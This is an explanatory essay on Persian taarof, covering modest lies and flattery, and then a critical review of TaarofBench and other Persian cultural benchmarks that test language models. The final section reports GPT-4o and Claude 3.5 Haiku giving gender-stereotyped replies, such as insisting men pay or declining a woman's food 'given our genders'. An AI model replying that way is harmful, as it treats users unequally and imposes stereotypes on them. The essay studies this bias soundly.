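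The averages for the Canadian children may even be correct. The story never says outright that the girl is insincere when she repeats her offer, and a child in Montreal could easily take it for a generous present. The honest version has a similar problem, because the girl takes back a gift as well as telling the truth. The study's text and table agree that all three groups rated this version badly, but the children may have disliked the broken promise more than the honesty.

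The stories about modesty give a clearer result, and for these the text and the averages match. At 5 and 7, children in Tehran thought it very bad to deny a good deed, but by 9 they thought it good. The Canadian children still disapproved, and so did the Persian-Canadian children, though less strongly at 11. Over the same years, the Tehran children's average rating of a child who admitted to the good deed fell from 5.88 to 3.39.

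The claim that courteous falsehoods are harmless because nobody believes them doesn't fit this case well. The classmate who asks about the tidy room doesn't know who cleaned it, so the denial misleads her. The older children in Tehran approved of the denial anyway. They seem to have judged it by its modesty, without requiring that the listener see through it.

People can approve of modest lies and still prefer honesty in general. In *When Honesty Meets Modesty*, Chinese children and adults judged people who had either lied or told the truth about their achievements. They preferred the truth-tellers overall, but less strongly when the lie was modest. Shohoudi Mojdehi asked about single statements rather than people, and someone can approve of a modest lie without finding the person who told it more likeable.

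### Flattery, burdens and power

Even if taarof deceives nobody, some of it may still be manipulative. The villager in Beeman's book who praised a rich landowner before asking for a favour could succeed even if the landowner knew what he was doing, because a man who had just been called the greatest in the village would look mean if he refused. Encyclopaedia Iranica describes this as invoking *noblesse oblige*, the duty of the powerful to be generous.

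Commerce is a milder case. One of Koutlaki's informants said that shopkeepers refuse payment so that customers will come back, even if the prices are slightly higher than elsewhere. Customers know the goods aren't free, but they like being treated as honoured guests and may pay a little extra for it. Whether that is manipulation or just good service probably depends on how much extra they pay.

There is better evidence that taarof is a burden. Many of the people Pourmohammadi and Haghighat surveyed complained about the pressure to use it. Encyclopaedia Iranica adds that taarof can come close to aggression when people try to outdo each other in generosity. This doesn't make taarof insincere, since people can resent having to buy a birthday present for someone they love. But it is evidence against Koutlaki's view that Iranians don't feel weighed down by their social debts, at least as a description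 of all Iranians.

Taarof might also shield powerful people from criticism. Encyclopaedia Iranica credits it with making social life pleasant and with hiding discord "under a veil of politesse", and hiding discord tends to benefit whoever is in charge. Juniors who wait for a question and then answer "whatever you command" tell their superiors nothing. This is an inference from how taarof works, and it would take a study of actual workplaces or families to show how often it keeps criticism unspoken. Taarof can also harm the powerful, because a director whose staff only ever defer to him may be the last to hear that a plan is failing.

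## How well do language models handle taarof?

Reza immediately recognised Ali's invitation as a courtesy, but the language models that Gohari Sadr and colleagues tested on TaarofBench mostly missed such cues. In the scenarios that called for taarof, the five models gave the reply Iranians would expect only 34 to 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 82 per cent for native Persian speakers. All five models date from 2024, so models from late 2026 may score differently.

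### How the test works

The researchers wrote 150 scenarios based on the 30 types of taarof they had found in academic and cultural references. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, then wrote two variants of each, for a total of 450. (One passage of the article gives 100 original scenarios, but only 150 fits this total.) Five native speakers with backgrounds in linguistics, social science or language technology reviewed all the scenarios and the expected replies.

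Each scenario is a tuple, or ordered list, of six parts:

I = {E, R_u, R_m, C, U, A_exp}

The table shows what each part stands for and how it looks in the scenario about borrowing eggs.

| Part | What it stands for | In this scenario |
|---|---|---|
| E | The environment | An apartment |
| R_u | The user's role | A woman |
| R_m | The model's role | Her neighbour |
| C | The context | The neighbour has run out of eggs and has come to borrow some |
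| U | What the user says | "Come in, don't just stand at the door." |
| A_exp | The expected behaviour | The neighbour turns down the invitation at first |

The model gets the first five parts as a role-play prompt, set in Iran, with an instruction to take the next turn in English and add nothing else. It sees no worked examples, and it doesn't see the expected behaviour. A reply such as "Thank you, I'd love to" would fail. "You're very kind, but I won't disturb you, I only need two eggs" would pass. (Both replies are invented.)

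GPT-4 also marks the replies. It gets the scene, the model's reply and the expected behaviour, and answers yes or no to the question "Does Person B's response meet the expectation?" A model's accuracy is the share of scenarios marked yes. Marking requires very little knowledge of taarof, because the prompt includes the expected behaviour.

The scenarios cover 12 topics, including gifts, compliments, requests, invitations, payment, and food and drink. About 70 per cent are taarof-expected, meaning they call for ritual courtesy. The other 30 per cent are non-taarof and call for a direct reply, like the one in which a cooking instructor wants an honest opinion of her cake. Including both kinds prevents a model from doing well just by refusing everything.

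In 44 per cent of cases the model has to begin the taarof. In another 26 per cent it has to recognise a set courtesy and respond properly, for example by turning down an invitation. In the remaining 31 per cent the user has begun the taarof and the model has to return it, as friends do when they insist on paying the bill.

### The scores

Gohari Sadr and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Meta's small model Llama 3 8B, and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 8B trained further on Persian text. They also gave 30 of the scenarios to three groups of 11 people. The table gives the percentage of replies that met the expectation.

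| Who replied | Taarof-expected scenarios | Non-taarof scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8 | 90.9 |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0 | 87.3 |
| People with no Iranian background | 42.3 | 81.8 |
| The five models | 34–42 | 76–93 |

When prompted in English, the two smallest models, Llama 3 and Dorna, scored highest on the taarof-expected scenarios, with 41.7 and 40.7 per cent. DeepSeek V3 scored 36.6 per cent, and all five models were close together. Every model did better in Persian.

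The high scores on non-taarof scenarios are weak evidence that models understand taarof, because a model that nearly always answers directly will get most of these scenarios right even if it knows nothing about Iran. People with no Iranian background also got 81.8 per cent of them right. Only the native speakers scored high on both taarof and non-taarof scenarios, which suggests that they were telling the two apart.

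The models' results closely resemble those of the non-Iranians, but the models answered all 450 scenarios and the people only 30. In one scenario, a man suggests that friends meet at his home next time, and a friend says her home would be better. Iranians expect him to insist on hosting. One non-Iranian answered incorrectly by giving way, explaining that he didn't want the friend to think him rude.

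The native speakers' score comes from only 11 people, and a different 11 could easily have scored several points higher or lower. It probably represents 180 acceptable replies out of 220, since the published percentages fit 20 taarof-expected scenarios per person. The gaps between the groups are about 20 points each, which is harder to explain by who happened to take part, and the groups rank in the order their familiarity with taarof would predict.

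The native speakers met the expectation in only 81.8 per cent of the taarof-expected scenarios, and Gohari Sadr and colleagues treat that figure as the realistic ceiling for a model. That seems fair, since a model that scored 100 per cent would follow the written rules more closely than Iranians do.

### An overall score that doesn't add up

The article also gives each model one overall score for all the scenarios. DeepSeek V3 comes first with 56.2 per cent, Llama 3 second with 54.8, and the other three score between 52.0 and 52.4. DeepSeek V3's figure can't be right if the other published numbers are. It scored 36.6 per cent on the taarof-expected scenarios, and no model scored above 93 per cent on the rest. With a 70/30 split, the most it could have scored overall is:

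0.7 × 36.6 + 0.3 × 93 = 25.6 + 27.9 = 53.5

If exactly 30 per cent of the scenarios were non-taarof, DeepSeek V3 would have needed to score about 102 per cent on them to reach 56.2 per cent overall. Other figures in the article imply that the share is about 31 per cent, but even then the model would have had to get practically all of them right.

Llama 3's overall score also looks doubtful. For a later experiment, the researchers split the 450 scenarios into a training set of 345 and a test set of 105. Before any extra training, Llama 3 scored 54.8 per cent on the training set and 43.8 per cent on the test set, which combine to about 52 per cent. Yet the researchers report 54.8 per cent for all 450, the same as the training-set score. The same experiment's results give Llama 3 about 39 per cent on taarof-expected scenarios instead of 41.7, which would place it behind Dorna. The models replied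 with their usual degree of randomness, so a second run could differ by a few points.

None of this affects the main finding, since an error of two or three points is small beside a gap of 40. But it leaves little reason to say that DeepSeek V3 did best overall, or that any of the five models handled taarof better than the others. The overall score isn't very informative anyway, because it depends heavily on the share of non-taarof scenarios in the test, and every model scored far higher on those.

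### Gifts, compliments and requests

All five models did best on gifts. Gohari Sadr and colleagues think this is because Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette also involve refusing a gift at first, so the custom probably appeared in the models' training data. Compliments and requests were the hardest topics.

At a dinner party, for example, the host tells a neighbour not to hesitate to ask for anything else he would like. A guest who knows taarof would still be reluctant to ask, because the request could put the host to trouble. Llama 3, playing the neighbour, answered that it had been hoping to taste the kebabs she was making earlier. Most English-speaking hosts would find this polite, since she had told the guest to ask.

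Individual models were strong in different topics. DeepSeek V3 scored 64.3 per cent on payment but struggled with requests. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 60.5 per cent on what the researchers call positional actions, presumably such as who takes the better seat, and Dorna scored 47.4. These two scores are consistent with 23 and 18 correct answers out of 38 scenarios. A difference of five scenarios is too small to show that one model understood these actions better than the other.

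The scores by topic also seem to combine taarof-expected and non-taarof scenarios. Gohari Sadr and colleagues describe 47.4 per cent as one of Dorna's lower topic scores, although its average on taarof-expected scenarios alone was 40.7. If the two kinds are mixed, a topic will look easier when it contains more scenarios that call for a direct reply. The gift topic includes at least one such scenario, the souvenirs at the gala dinner, so the mix may partly explain the models' success with gifts.

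### Polite replies that break the rules

When a model failed at taarof, its reply was usually still polite. Gohari Sadr and colleagues ran Llama 3's replies through Polite Guard, an Intel program that sorts text into four classes of politeness. It rated 84.5 per cent of them "polite" or "somewhat polite", but only 41.7 per cent met the expectation in taarof-expected scenarios.

If both percentages describe the same replies, at least 43 per cent were polite and wrong. The figure could be as high as 58 per cent, depending on how many of the impolite replies were wrong.

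In one scenario, a colleague at lunch offers the model some food. When the colleague was a man, Llama 3 thanked him and said it would love to try some. Polite Guard rated the reply polite, and by the usual standards of English it is. But the reply accepts the first offer, which an Iranian colleague wouldn't expect. The same words would be right for the cooking instructor with the new cake, so a program that looks only at wording can't tell whether the person should have accepted.

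In another scenario, a student reads a classmate's essay and says, "You have an admirable talent in handwriting." Llama 3 answered, "Thank you, that means a lot to me," and added that it had been practising a lot lately to make its handwriting more beautiful and legible. Polite Guard again rated the reply polite, but GPT-4 marked it as a failure because the student is expected to play the compliment down. A reply with the Persian formula "your eyes see it as beautiful" would presumably have passed.

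This second example is weaker evidence than the first. The studies of compliments found that Iranian students often accept praise, so many of them might well have answered as Llama 3 did.

Gohari Sadr and colleagues took the rule from Motaghi-Tabari and de Beuzeville's study of compliments. In their reference list, they summarise it as saying that a person *may* refuse a compliment and play it down, but in their scenarios a person *should* do so. Yet the Persians in Iran in Motaghi-Tabari and de Beuzeville's study did either of these in less than a tenth of their replies. Compliments may therefore be one of the hardest topics partly because the test requires these responses more often than Iranians give them.

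The lunch example doesn't have this weakness, since nearly every account of taarof describes refusing food at first. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the gap between the two percentages to illustrate construct validity, or whether a test measures what its name suggests. It points out that a model can score well for politeness by Western standards without behaving appropriately everywhere. The handwriting example raises the question of construct validity for TaarofBench too, at least for compliments.

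### GPT-4 as writer and judge

To check GPT-4's marking, Gohari Sadr and colleagues labelled 50 randomly chosen replies by hand. They agreed with GPT-4 on 47 of them, or 94 per cent. Because the sample is small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be as low as 84 per cent, but errors on that scale would not change the overall findings. If GPT-4 mismarked 16 per cent of the replies that met the expectation and 16 per cent of those that did not, a model that met it 40 per cent of the time would score about 43 per cent.

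Some individual pass/fail decisions are odd, though. In one scenario, a grandfather invites his grandchild to sit in the front of the car, and the expected behaviour is to leave the better seat to the older person. Llama 3 failed when it asked to sit in the back because it liked to look at the countryside. After extra training, it passed when it asked to sit in the back because it didn't want to take the grandfather's seat. Both replies leave him the front seat. The second is closer to taarof because it puts him first, but the written expectation mentions only the seat.

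GPT-4 could also be a lenient judge. In one scenario, a friend at a cinema offers to buy the popcorn, and the expected behaviour is to insist on paying. GPT-4 passed a reply from a trained version of Llama 3 that included the words "You're a guest in our home", which an Iranian friend would probably have found baffling there. GPT-4 answers a narrow question, so a reply can pass if it makes the right move, even in words nobody would use.

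GPT-4 judged the replies and might have favoured GPT-4o, a closely related model. Any such bias can't have helped much, since GPT-4o scored lower than both Llama 3 and Dorna.

The variants that GPT-4 wrote cause a different problem. Its instructions were to change the surface of a scenario but keep the topic and the expected behaviour. In one original, two friends have finished a meal, and one says, "You are my guest this time, so I'll pay." In the variant, two roommates are buying popcorn, and one says, "I got this one, you paid last time." This roommate has a practical reason for paying, so the offer could easily be a sincere attempt to take turns. The other roommate may still be right to insist on paying, but the case for it is weaker.

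The five reviewers also let through some scenes that don't sound very Iranian. In one, a professor at a university in Iran invites all the students to a Thanksgiving dinner. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (Branco, Silva and colleagues, 2026) criticises another culture test for a similar mistake, a question about what people in China eat at Thanksgiving.

Variants also make the test look larger than it is. A model that gets the restaurant bill wrong will probably get the popcorn wrong too, so three related scenarios provide less information than three unrelated ones. If each group of three counted as one, there would be only about 105 taarof-expected situations, and a score near 40 per cent would have a margin of error of roughly nine points either way. This is another reason not to rank the five models, though the gap between them and the native speakers is far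 too large for this uncertainty to explain.

### One turn at a time

Each model wrote only one reply, which is a small part of most taarof exchanges. When Leila invited Nasrin to dinner from the taxi, the ritual and sincere versions of the invitation were identical for four turns. TaarofBench can show whether a model would decline Leila's first invitation, but not whether it would detect the sign of sincerity in the fifth turn, that her husband had already cooked for four.

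The test also can't show whether a model knows when to stop refusing. A model that would refuse tea once and then accept it gets the same mark as one that would keep refusing until the host stopped offering. A few scenarios get round this by summarising earlier exchanges, such as one in which the host has offered chocolate several times and now insists. But the model still has to respond only once, and it doesn't have to keep track of the offers itself.

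Gohari Sadr and colleagues recognise this limit. They chose single turns because the results are easier to interpret, and suggest that longer exchanges could show whether a model stays consistent. They also note that the test leaves out gestures and tone of voice.

The models played Iranian guests, friends and employees, which is a different task from helping a courteous Iranian user. A model might play a guest badly and still understand that a user who writes "I don't want to trouble you" would like some help, or it might play a guest well and miss this.

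### Whose taarof?

TaarofBench gives one expected behaviour for each scenario, but Iranians differ in how much taarof they use. The older speakers whom Pourmohammadi recorded used more of it. Many scenarios give the speakers' roles but not their ages. A reply that would disappoint a retired headmaster might seem normal to a 20-year-old, but the test cannot score it as correct.

The references behind the expected behaviours vary in quality. Of the 30 types of taarof, 12 are based at least partly on two works from 2024: an article on the uses of taarof and the Cultural Atlas, an Australian website that describes the customs of many countries. Such guides help visitors but tend to state customs as rules. Beeman and Koutlaki, who both watched or recorded people practising taarof, described far more room for judgement.

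Gohari Sadr and colleagues acknowledge that their test records taarof at one moment and that customs change. They also had native speakers review the scenarios, which should have removed the most dated expectations. The 11 native speakers in the human study agreed with one another on 88 per cent of their replies, which suggests that most scenarios have a widely accepted answer. But they could share a view of what taarof requires and still behave differently at a friend's house.

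### Is the test too narrow?

Branco and colleagues object more generally that a test of "politeness conventions" is too specific. They want tests that measure how well a model fits a culture as a whole, including the many things that people regard as their own. They put TaarofBench in the same category as tests made entirely of a country's proverbs.

The objection is sound as a warning about what the scores mean. A model could score 80 per cent on TaarofBench and know nothing about Persian poetry, school life in Tabriz or what people cook for a funeral, so it would be wrong to describe the score as a measure of how well a model understands Iran. Anyone choosing a model for Iranian users would need other tests as well.

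Gohari Sadr and colleagues chose to study one custom in depth because, they argue, this allowed them to develop a reliable method that other researchers could apply to other customs. They also point out that most earlier tests use multiple-choice questions, and picking the right answer from a list is easier than producing it in conversation. In a taarof scenario, the model has to work out what to say from the roles and the setting.

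Some of Branco and colleagues' own evidence supports the case for depth. They argue that broad tests based on facts about a country are often too easy because those facts are widely available online. On PerCul, a Persian multiple-choice test about short stories, the best model was only 11.3 points behind people when the test came out. On the TaarofBench scenarios where taarof is expected, the best model was 40 points behind. TaarofBench, the narrower test, revealed a weakness that PerCul largely missed, although the two tested different models in different formats.

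Branco and colleagues also think a good test should separate models with special training in a culture from models without it. TaarofBench clearly separated native, heritage and non-Iranian speakers, but it hardly separated Dorna from Llama 3, the model it came from. Training on Persian text probably hadn't taught Dorna much taarof, which is how Gohari Sadr and colleagues interpret the result, though it could also reflect a weakness in the test. A later experiment supports their interpretation, because Llama 3's score rose sharply once they trained it on taarof itself.

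### Newer models

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published TaarofBench scores for models released in 2025 or 2026. Van Duijn and colleagues still cite the old scores in their October 2026 textbook, reporting that "frontier models" fall more than 40 per cent short of native speakers. The gap is in percentage points, and the models are two years old. Two of them, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, were already small for their time.

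Researchers have tested some newer models on other Persian material. *TARAZ* (2026) uses short-answer questions about Persian culture to test GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3 and Dorna. Such questions measure cultural knowledge, but a model might correctly explain that a guest should refuse tea at first and still accept the first offer when it plays the guest.

DivanBench comes closer. Its 315 questions are meant to distinguish knowing a custom from applying it. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, lists taarof, giving way at doors and a "three-times rule" among the customs covered. It presents a guest's refusals as a three-step ritual that any Iranian child would recognise. That is simpler than what Koutlaki recorded in the bazaar, where a shopkeeper refused payment eight times. A model could therefore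 do well on such questions by learning a rule that real conversations often break.

Newer models would probably score higher on TaarofBench, if only because they are better at most tasks that involve context. Van Duijn and colleagues expect that models will adapt better to people's manners with memory and more information about the user, but they say there is still little evidence for this. It is not yet known how much of the 40-point gap remains.

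Even a high score could be misleading, because Gohari Sadr and colleagues have put their scenarios and the expected behaviours online, and a newer model may have seen the answers in training. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the same problem with classic tests of whether children understand that other people can hold false beliefs. Language models passed these tests, but the questions and answers were widely available on the web, and the models did much worse on slightly altered stories. Researchers could check for this by writing new taarof scenarios and asking Iranians of different ages for the expected replies.

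## Why do models give the wrong answer?

A model that accepts tea at the first offer may never have learned that Iranians usually refuse a first offer, or it may have learned this and not used it. One reply isn't enough to tell which. Giving the model more facts about Iran would help only if it lacked them.

Gohari Sadr and colleagues partly separated the two by changing the prompts for the scenarios that call for taarof. In one experiment they translated the scenarios into Persian. In another they kept the English but deleted the words "in Iran", so a chess class in Iran became a chess class. The table shows how each change affected the scores, in percentage points.

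| Model | Persian instead of English | English without "in Iran" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +33.1 | little change |
| DeepSeek V3 | +32.0 | little change |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | +25.2 | little change |
| Llama 3 8B | +12.8 | −11.7 |
| Dorna | +11.0 | −4.5 |

### Knowledge that English doesn't bring out

DeepSeek V3 scored 36.6 per cent on the English version and 68.6 per cent on the Persian translation. The first score is 45 points below native speakers' score on the English version, and the second is 13 points below it. The translation adds no instructions about taarof, so the model must already have had much of the knowledge it needed and failed to apply it in English.

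The larger models did about as well without "in Iran" as with it, so those words can't have influenced their replies much. Their successes in English may not depend much on knowledge of Iran. People with no Iranian background did about as well as these models, presumably by being polite in their own way, and the models could have done the same. Llama 3, however, did use those words, since its score fell without them.

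It is less clear what the Persian prompts supplied. The models may have recognised set phrases that Iranians use when making an offer, but the only translated scenario that Gohari Sadr and colleagues print is fairly literal. In it, an assistant professor tells a senior colleague "I suggest that you begin first", without the *befarmāyid* an Iranian would probably use. The translation adds *šomā*, a respectful form of "you" that English lacks. A model replying in Persian can also draw on formulas such as "I don't want to be a trouble", which probably appear many times after invitations in its training data.

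Some of the gain could come from how the replies were marked. GPT-4 may be more lenient towards a reply full of Persian courtesies, and the researchers, who checked 50 replies, reported one agreement figure rather than one for each language. A model that refused everything in Persian would also score higher on these scenarios. The results for non-taarof scenarios would show whether this happened, but Gohari Sadr and colleagues plot them in a chart without discussing them. Neither problem seems likely to account for 30 points.

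*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that models can hold cultural knowledge without using it. Pumpkins in Japan are mostly green, but GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is. It answered "green" only when the question mentioned Japan.

One study tested seven models on questions in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. Each question had two possible answers, such as whether George or Sergey is a common name "here". Models usually scored more than 10 points higher on an English question that began "I live in Russia" than on a Russian question that named no country. Adding a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, removed most of the difference.

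Veselovsky and colleagues then brought out the local answers without changing the prompt at all. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for prompts that gave the cultural context, averaged those for prompts that didn't, and subtracted one from the other:

v = (average with context) − (average without context)

When the model answered a new question, the researchers multiplied the vector v by a chosen strength and added the result to the model's activations. This moved the answers towards the local culture, and a v calculated from questions about names also worked on questions about cities. The researchers hadn't given the model any new facts, so it must already have contained the ones it used in these answers.

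These results seem to conflict with TaarofBench, where naming the country did little for the larger models and changing the language did a lot. But the printed translation still says "in Iran", so the Persian prompts gave models both the country and the language. Nobody tested Persian without the country. The tasks also differ. Choosing Sergey over George after reading "I live in Russia" takes only one more step, while responding to an invitation from a neighbour in Iran requires recognising that a custom applies and then producing a suitable refusal.

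### How much comes from the language itself?

Other tests also find that models do better on cultural questions in the local language, though by much less. In *CulturALL* (2026), a benchmark covering 14 languages, models scored 36.4 per cent on questions translated into English, about 8 points below their score on the originals. *CulturALL* suggests this is because the original language carries some of the cultural setting, which translation weakens.

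*PerCul* (Moosavi Monazzah, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 592 short Persian stories, each hinting at some piece of Iranian culture without naming it. When the researchers had GPT-4o translate the stories into English, the best models' accuracy fell by 6.6 to 14.5 per cent. They found that the translation was at fault in 27 per cent of the questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had answered correctly in Persian but got wrong in English. For example, Persian has separate words for the bowls that hold powdered sugar, sugar lumps and crystal sugar, and all three became "sugar bowl". In another 19 per cent, the wording was correct but a cultural meaning had disappeared.

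The remaining 54 per cent of the stories were translated accurately, and the model still failed on them. Persian apparently helped the model draw on something that the same information in English didn't. But translation sometimes helped too, mostly by accident, because GPT-4o had added explanations. For example, it turned *tombak* into "Tombak (a type of Persian drum)", which almost reveals the answer.

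A plain comparison of scores can hide this kind of effect, because most models are simply better at English. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to allow for that with about 80 models and 13 languages, including Persian. They asked each model two sorts of question, some about the local culture and some with no local content, in both English and the local language. They then estimated the model's ability in each case and calculated:

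- LocalGap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on cultural questions
- GlobalGap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on the other questions
- KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

For the group of five languages that includes Persian, the average GlobalGap was −0.76 and the average LocalGap was −0.07. Models were clearly worse in these languages than in English in general, but about as good on local matters. The KnowledgeGap was therefore about 0.7. On this scale, a rise of 0.7 would take a model from answering half of a set of questions correctly to answering two thirds.

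The calculation assumes that a question is equally hard in both languages. Native speakers checked the translations, but a question about three kinds of bowl may well be harder in English, even in a careful translation. Some of the KnowledgeGap could therefore be meaning lost in translation. Zhang and colleagues tested factual knowledge, and the results were nearly the same in both languages. The much larger gain on TaarofBench suggests that Persian helps with taarof in some way beyond making facts easier to find, perhaps by supplying ready-made replies.

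### What newer models still miss

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested four newer models (GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) on a related problem. The models estimated how acceptable people in each of 90 societies would find 150 scenes, such as somebody flirting or reading a newspaper in a particular setting. The study compared these estimates with a survey of more than 25,000 people.

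The models underestimated the differences between societies by more than half. They were also poor at judging which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with an average correlation between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would be perfect. When the prompt named no society, the models' answers came closest to their own estimates for the United States in three cases out of four, and second closest in the fourth, but they weren't especially close to what Americans had actually said in the survey.

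In a smaller experiment with 16 societies, using the local language helped only modestly, removing between 22 and 69 per cent of the shortfall in the size of the differences between societies. None of the models reproduced the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, in either English or Arabic. A language can indicate roughly which part of the world is meant, but not which of several countries that share the language.

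Eriksson and colleagues say they can't tell whether the models lacked the knowledge or the prompts failed to bring it out. They found that models were better at predicting differences over kissing and flirting than over ordinary behaviour such as talking, perhaps because people write more explicitly about kissing and flirting. By that reasoning, basic facts about taarof should be fairly easy for a model to learn, since travel guides and articles about Iran mention it constantly. But people rarely write down how a particular refusal should sound between two particular people.

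Models seem to lack some of the knowledge they need, or at least can't easily retrieve it even in Persian. *TARAZ* asked models all its questions in Persian. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each got about 86 per cent right on everyday facts. On questions about Iranian social norms, no model reached 50 per cent, and GPT-5 got 47 per cent.

That drop exaggerates the difference in knowledge. The factual questions had almost four acceptable answers each on average, while each question about norms had only one, so a model could give a good answer that wasn't the expected one. In *Evaluating LLM Capabilities in Low-Resource Contexts*, Heierli, Ganjineh and Gavagnin (2025) also found that role-based prompts, which tell a model whom to speak as, only modestly improved how well four models matched Iranian norms.

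### Would more Persian text help?

Too little training on Persian may not be why models get taarof wrong. Dorna, a version of Llama 3 trained on more Persian, did no better than Llama 3 on TaarofBench in English. The published gains imply that it did worse in Persian, scoring 51.7 per cent against 54.5.

Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues say that Persian training made models worse on PerCul. Their figures for Dorna, a Persian model, don't really support this. It scored 44.0 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B scored 44.4, a difference of about two questions. The other Persian model they tested, PersianMind, scored only 3.3 per cent, but mostly because it kept replying that the right answer wasn't among the options. That is a serious fault in a multiple-choice test, but it shows little about how well the model knows Iranian culture.

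*TARAZ* compared six Persian-trained models with larger general ones and found that the Persian-trained models did much worse. Google's Gemma 2 27B, which had no special Persian training, beat all six on everyday facts. *TARAZ* gives three likely reasons: some of the models were trained on machine-translated text, most were small, and their training taught the format of a good answer without adding much cultural knowledge.

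Machine-translated training data seems a particularly plausible cause of mistakes with taarof. Maral's developers, for example, trained it on a Persian translation of Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers originally in English. A model trained this way could learn to say "Thank you, I'd love some" in fluent Persian without its training data ever showing an Iranian turning the food down. None of these studies tested this by training one model on translated conversations and an identical one on real Iranian conversations. They show that the Persian training these models received didn't help, but better Persian material still might.

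### Knowing a custom and applying it

A model might also be able to describe a custom and still not recognise when it applies. To test for this, DivanBench, from *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models*, has three kinds of question:

- 100 multiple-choice questions about facts, such as which fruit belongs on the table on Yalda night (the pomegranate)
- 53 multiple-choice questions about scenarios, such as why a mother won't let her feverish son eat melon (traditional medicine classes melon as a "cold" food)
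- 162 yes/no questions in 81 pairs, in which people either follow a custom or break it

In one of the pairs, an elderly aunt walks into a family gathering. Everyone younger stands up in the correct version, while in the other they stay seated and greet her warmly. The model has to say whether the family followed Persian tradition.

The researchers tested seven models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. These models are small by 2026 standards. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

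| Model | Facts | Scenarios | Accepts correct behaviour | Rejects violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 87 | 66 | 92 | 31 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83 | 65 | 84 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80 | 53 | 63 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75 | 60 | 74 | 48 |
| Qwen2 7B | 73 | 48 | 84 | 19 |
| Dorna2 8B | 73 | 54 | 91 | 30 |
| Aya 8B | 66 | 42 | 57 | 38 |

Every model did worse on scenarios than on facts, by 21 points on average. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap* treats this as evidence that models have memorised customs without learning how to use them. That may be right, but the two sets contain different questions, and the scenarios may just be harder. The melon question also depends on knowing which foods are classified as hot or cold, and a model that had never come across this classification would fail however well it reasoned. A fairer comparison would test each custom with both a factual question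 and a scenario, and would include Iranians' scores to show how hard each set is for people.

DivanBench also covers much more than taarof. Social etiquette is one of its seven categories, alongside weddings, omens, New Year traditions and supernatural beings, and the published results don't score it separately. A model could lose most of its points on questions about supernatural beings and still handle taarof correctly.

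### Saying yes too easily

The yes/no questions show a different weakness, called acquiescence bias. Most of the models readily accepted correct behaviour but also accepted violations. Qwen2 7B said yes to 84 per cent of the correct scenes and 81 per cent of the violations, so its answers barely distinguished between the two.

The article compares Llama 3.1 8B with Dorna2, a version of it with further training on Persian text. (The Dorna in TaarofBench is an earlier model, based on Llama 3.) Rejection of violations fell from 73 per cent in Llama 3.1 to 30 per cent in Dorna2, while acceptance of correct behaviour rose from 63 to 91 per cent. The article concludes that Persian training damaged the model's ability to reason about customs.

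Dorna2 had certainly become much readier to say yes, but it may have been nearly as good as before at telling a custom from its violation. This milder explanation fits the numbers at least as well. Psychologists who study yes/no judgements measure these two things separately. Their usual measure of how well someone tells the two kinds of case apart, called d′, is 0 for someone who is guessing and rises as they get better. The percentages above give a d′ of about 0.94 for Llama 3.1 and 0.82 for Dorna2. With 81 pairs, a difference that small could easily be chance.

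It is unclear why Dorna2 became readier to say yes. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap* suggests that Persian writing mostly mentions customs with approval, so a model learns to approve whenever a word like *taarof* or *esfand* (wild rue, burnt against the evil eye) appears. The researchers didn't examine the training text or try questions with such words removed, and their example of the aunt contains no such word. Dorna2 may also simply have become more agreeable, which could be tested by measuring how often it says yes to questions unrelated to culture.

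The evidence doesn't favour the idea that this tendency to say yes also makes models accept offers in TaarofBench. Llama 3 and Dorna scored almost the same on taarof, although their successors differ by 43 points in rejecting violations. This isn't conclusive because the versions differ, but approving of somebody else's behaviour is also quite a different task from replying to an offer.

PerCul provides some evidence that models notice the obvious details of a scene but miss what those details mean together. One story describes drums, a flute and dancing in a village by the sea. The correct answer is Bandari music, from Iran's southern coast, but some models chose "traditional coastal dance". Across the test, partly correct answers misled models most often. Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues conclude that models rely on surface details. However, anyone who is unsure is most likely to choose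 a nearly correct answer, so the pattern could also arise because models do not know the name of the music.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can also do what taarof requires for reasons unrelated to taarof. Gohari Sadr and colleagues found signs of this in 110 pairs of taarof scenarios that differed only in a character's gender. All five models met the expectation more often when the user was a woman, and the difference was statistically significant for two of them.

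| Model | User is a woman | User is a man |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.6 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 46.4 | 32.7 |

GPT-4o passed 48 scenarios when the user was a woman and 34 when the user was a man, while Claude passed 51 and 36. Although the expected behaviour was the same in both versions, each model passed about 30% fewer scenarios when the user was a man.

The replies often mentioned gender. When a woman in a restaurant offered to pay because her friend had paid last time, GPT-4o insisted on paying, as taarof requires, but explained that "it's customary in our culture for the man to cover the meal". When a woman offered to stay behind with the camping gear, Claude wouldn't let her, saying it wasn't safe for a woman to be alone. GPT-4o declined some of a female colleague's lunch, saying that sharing food would be inappropriate "given our genders". The models replied as if their character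 were a man, though the prompts hadn't said so.

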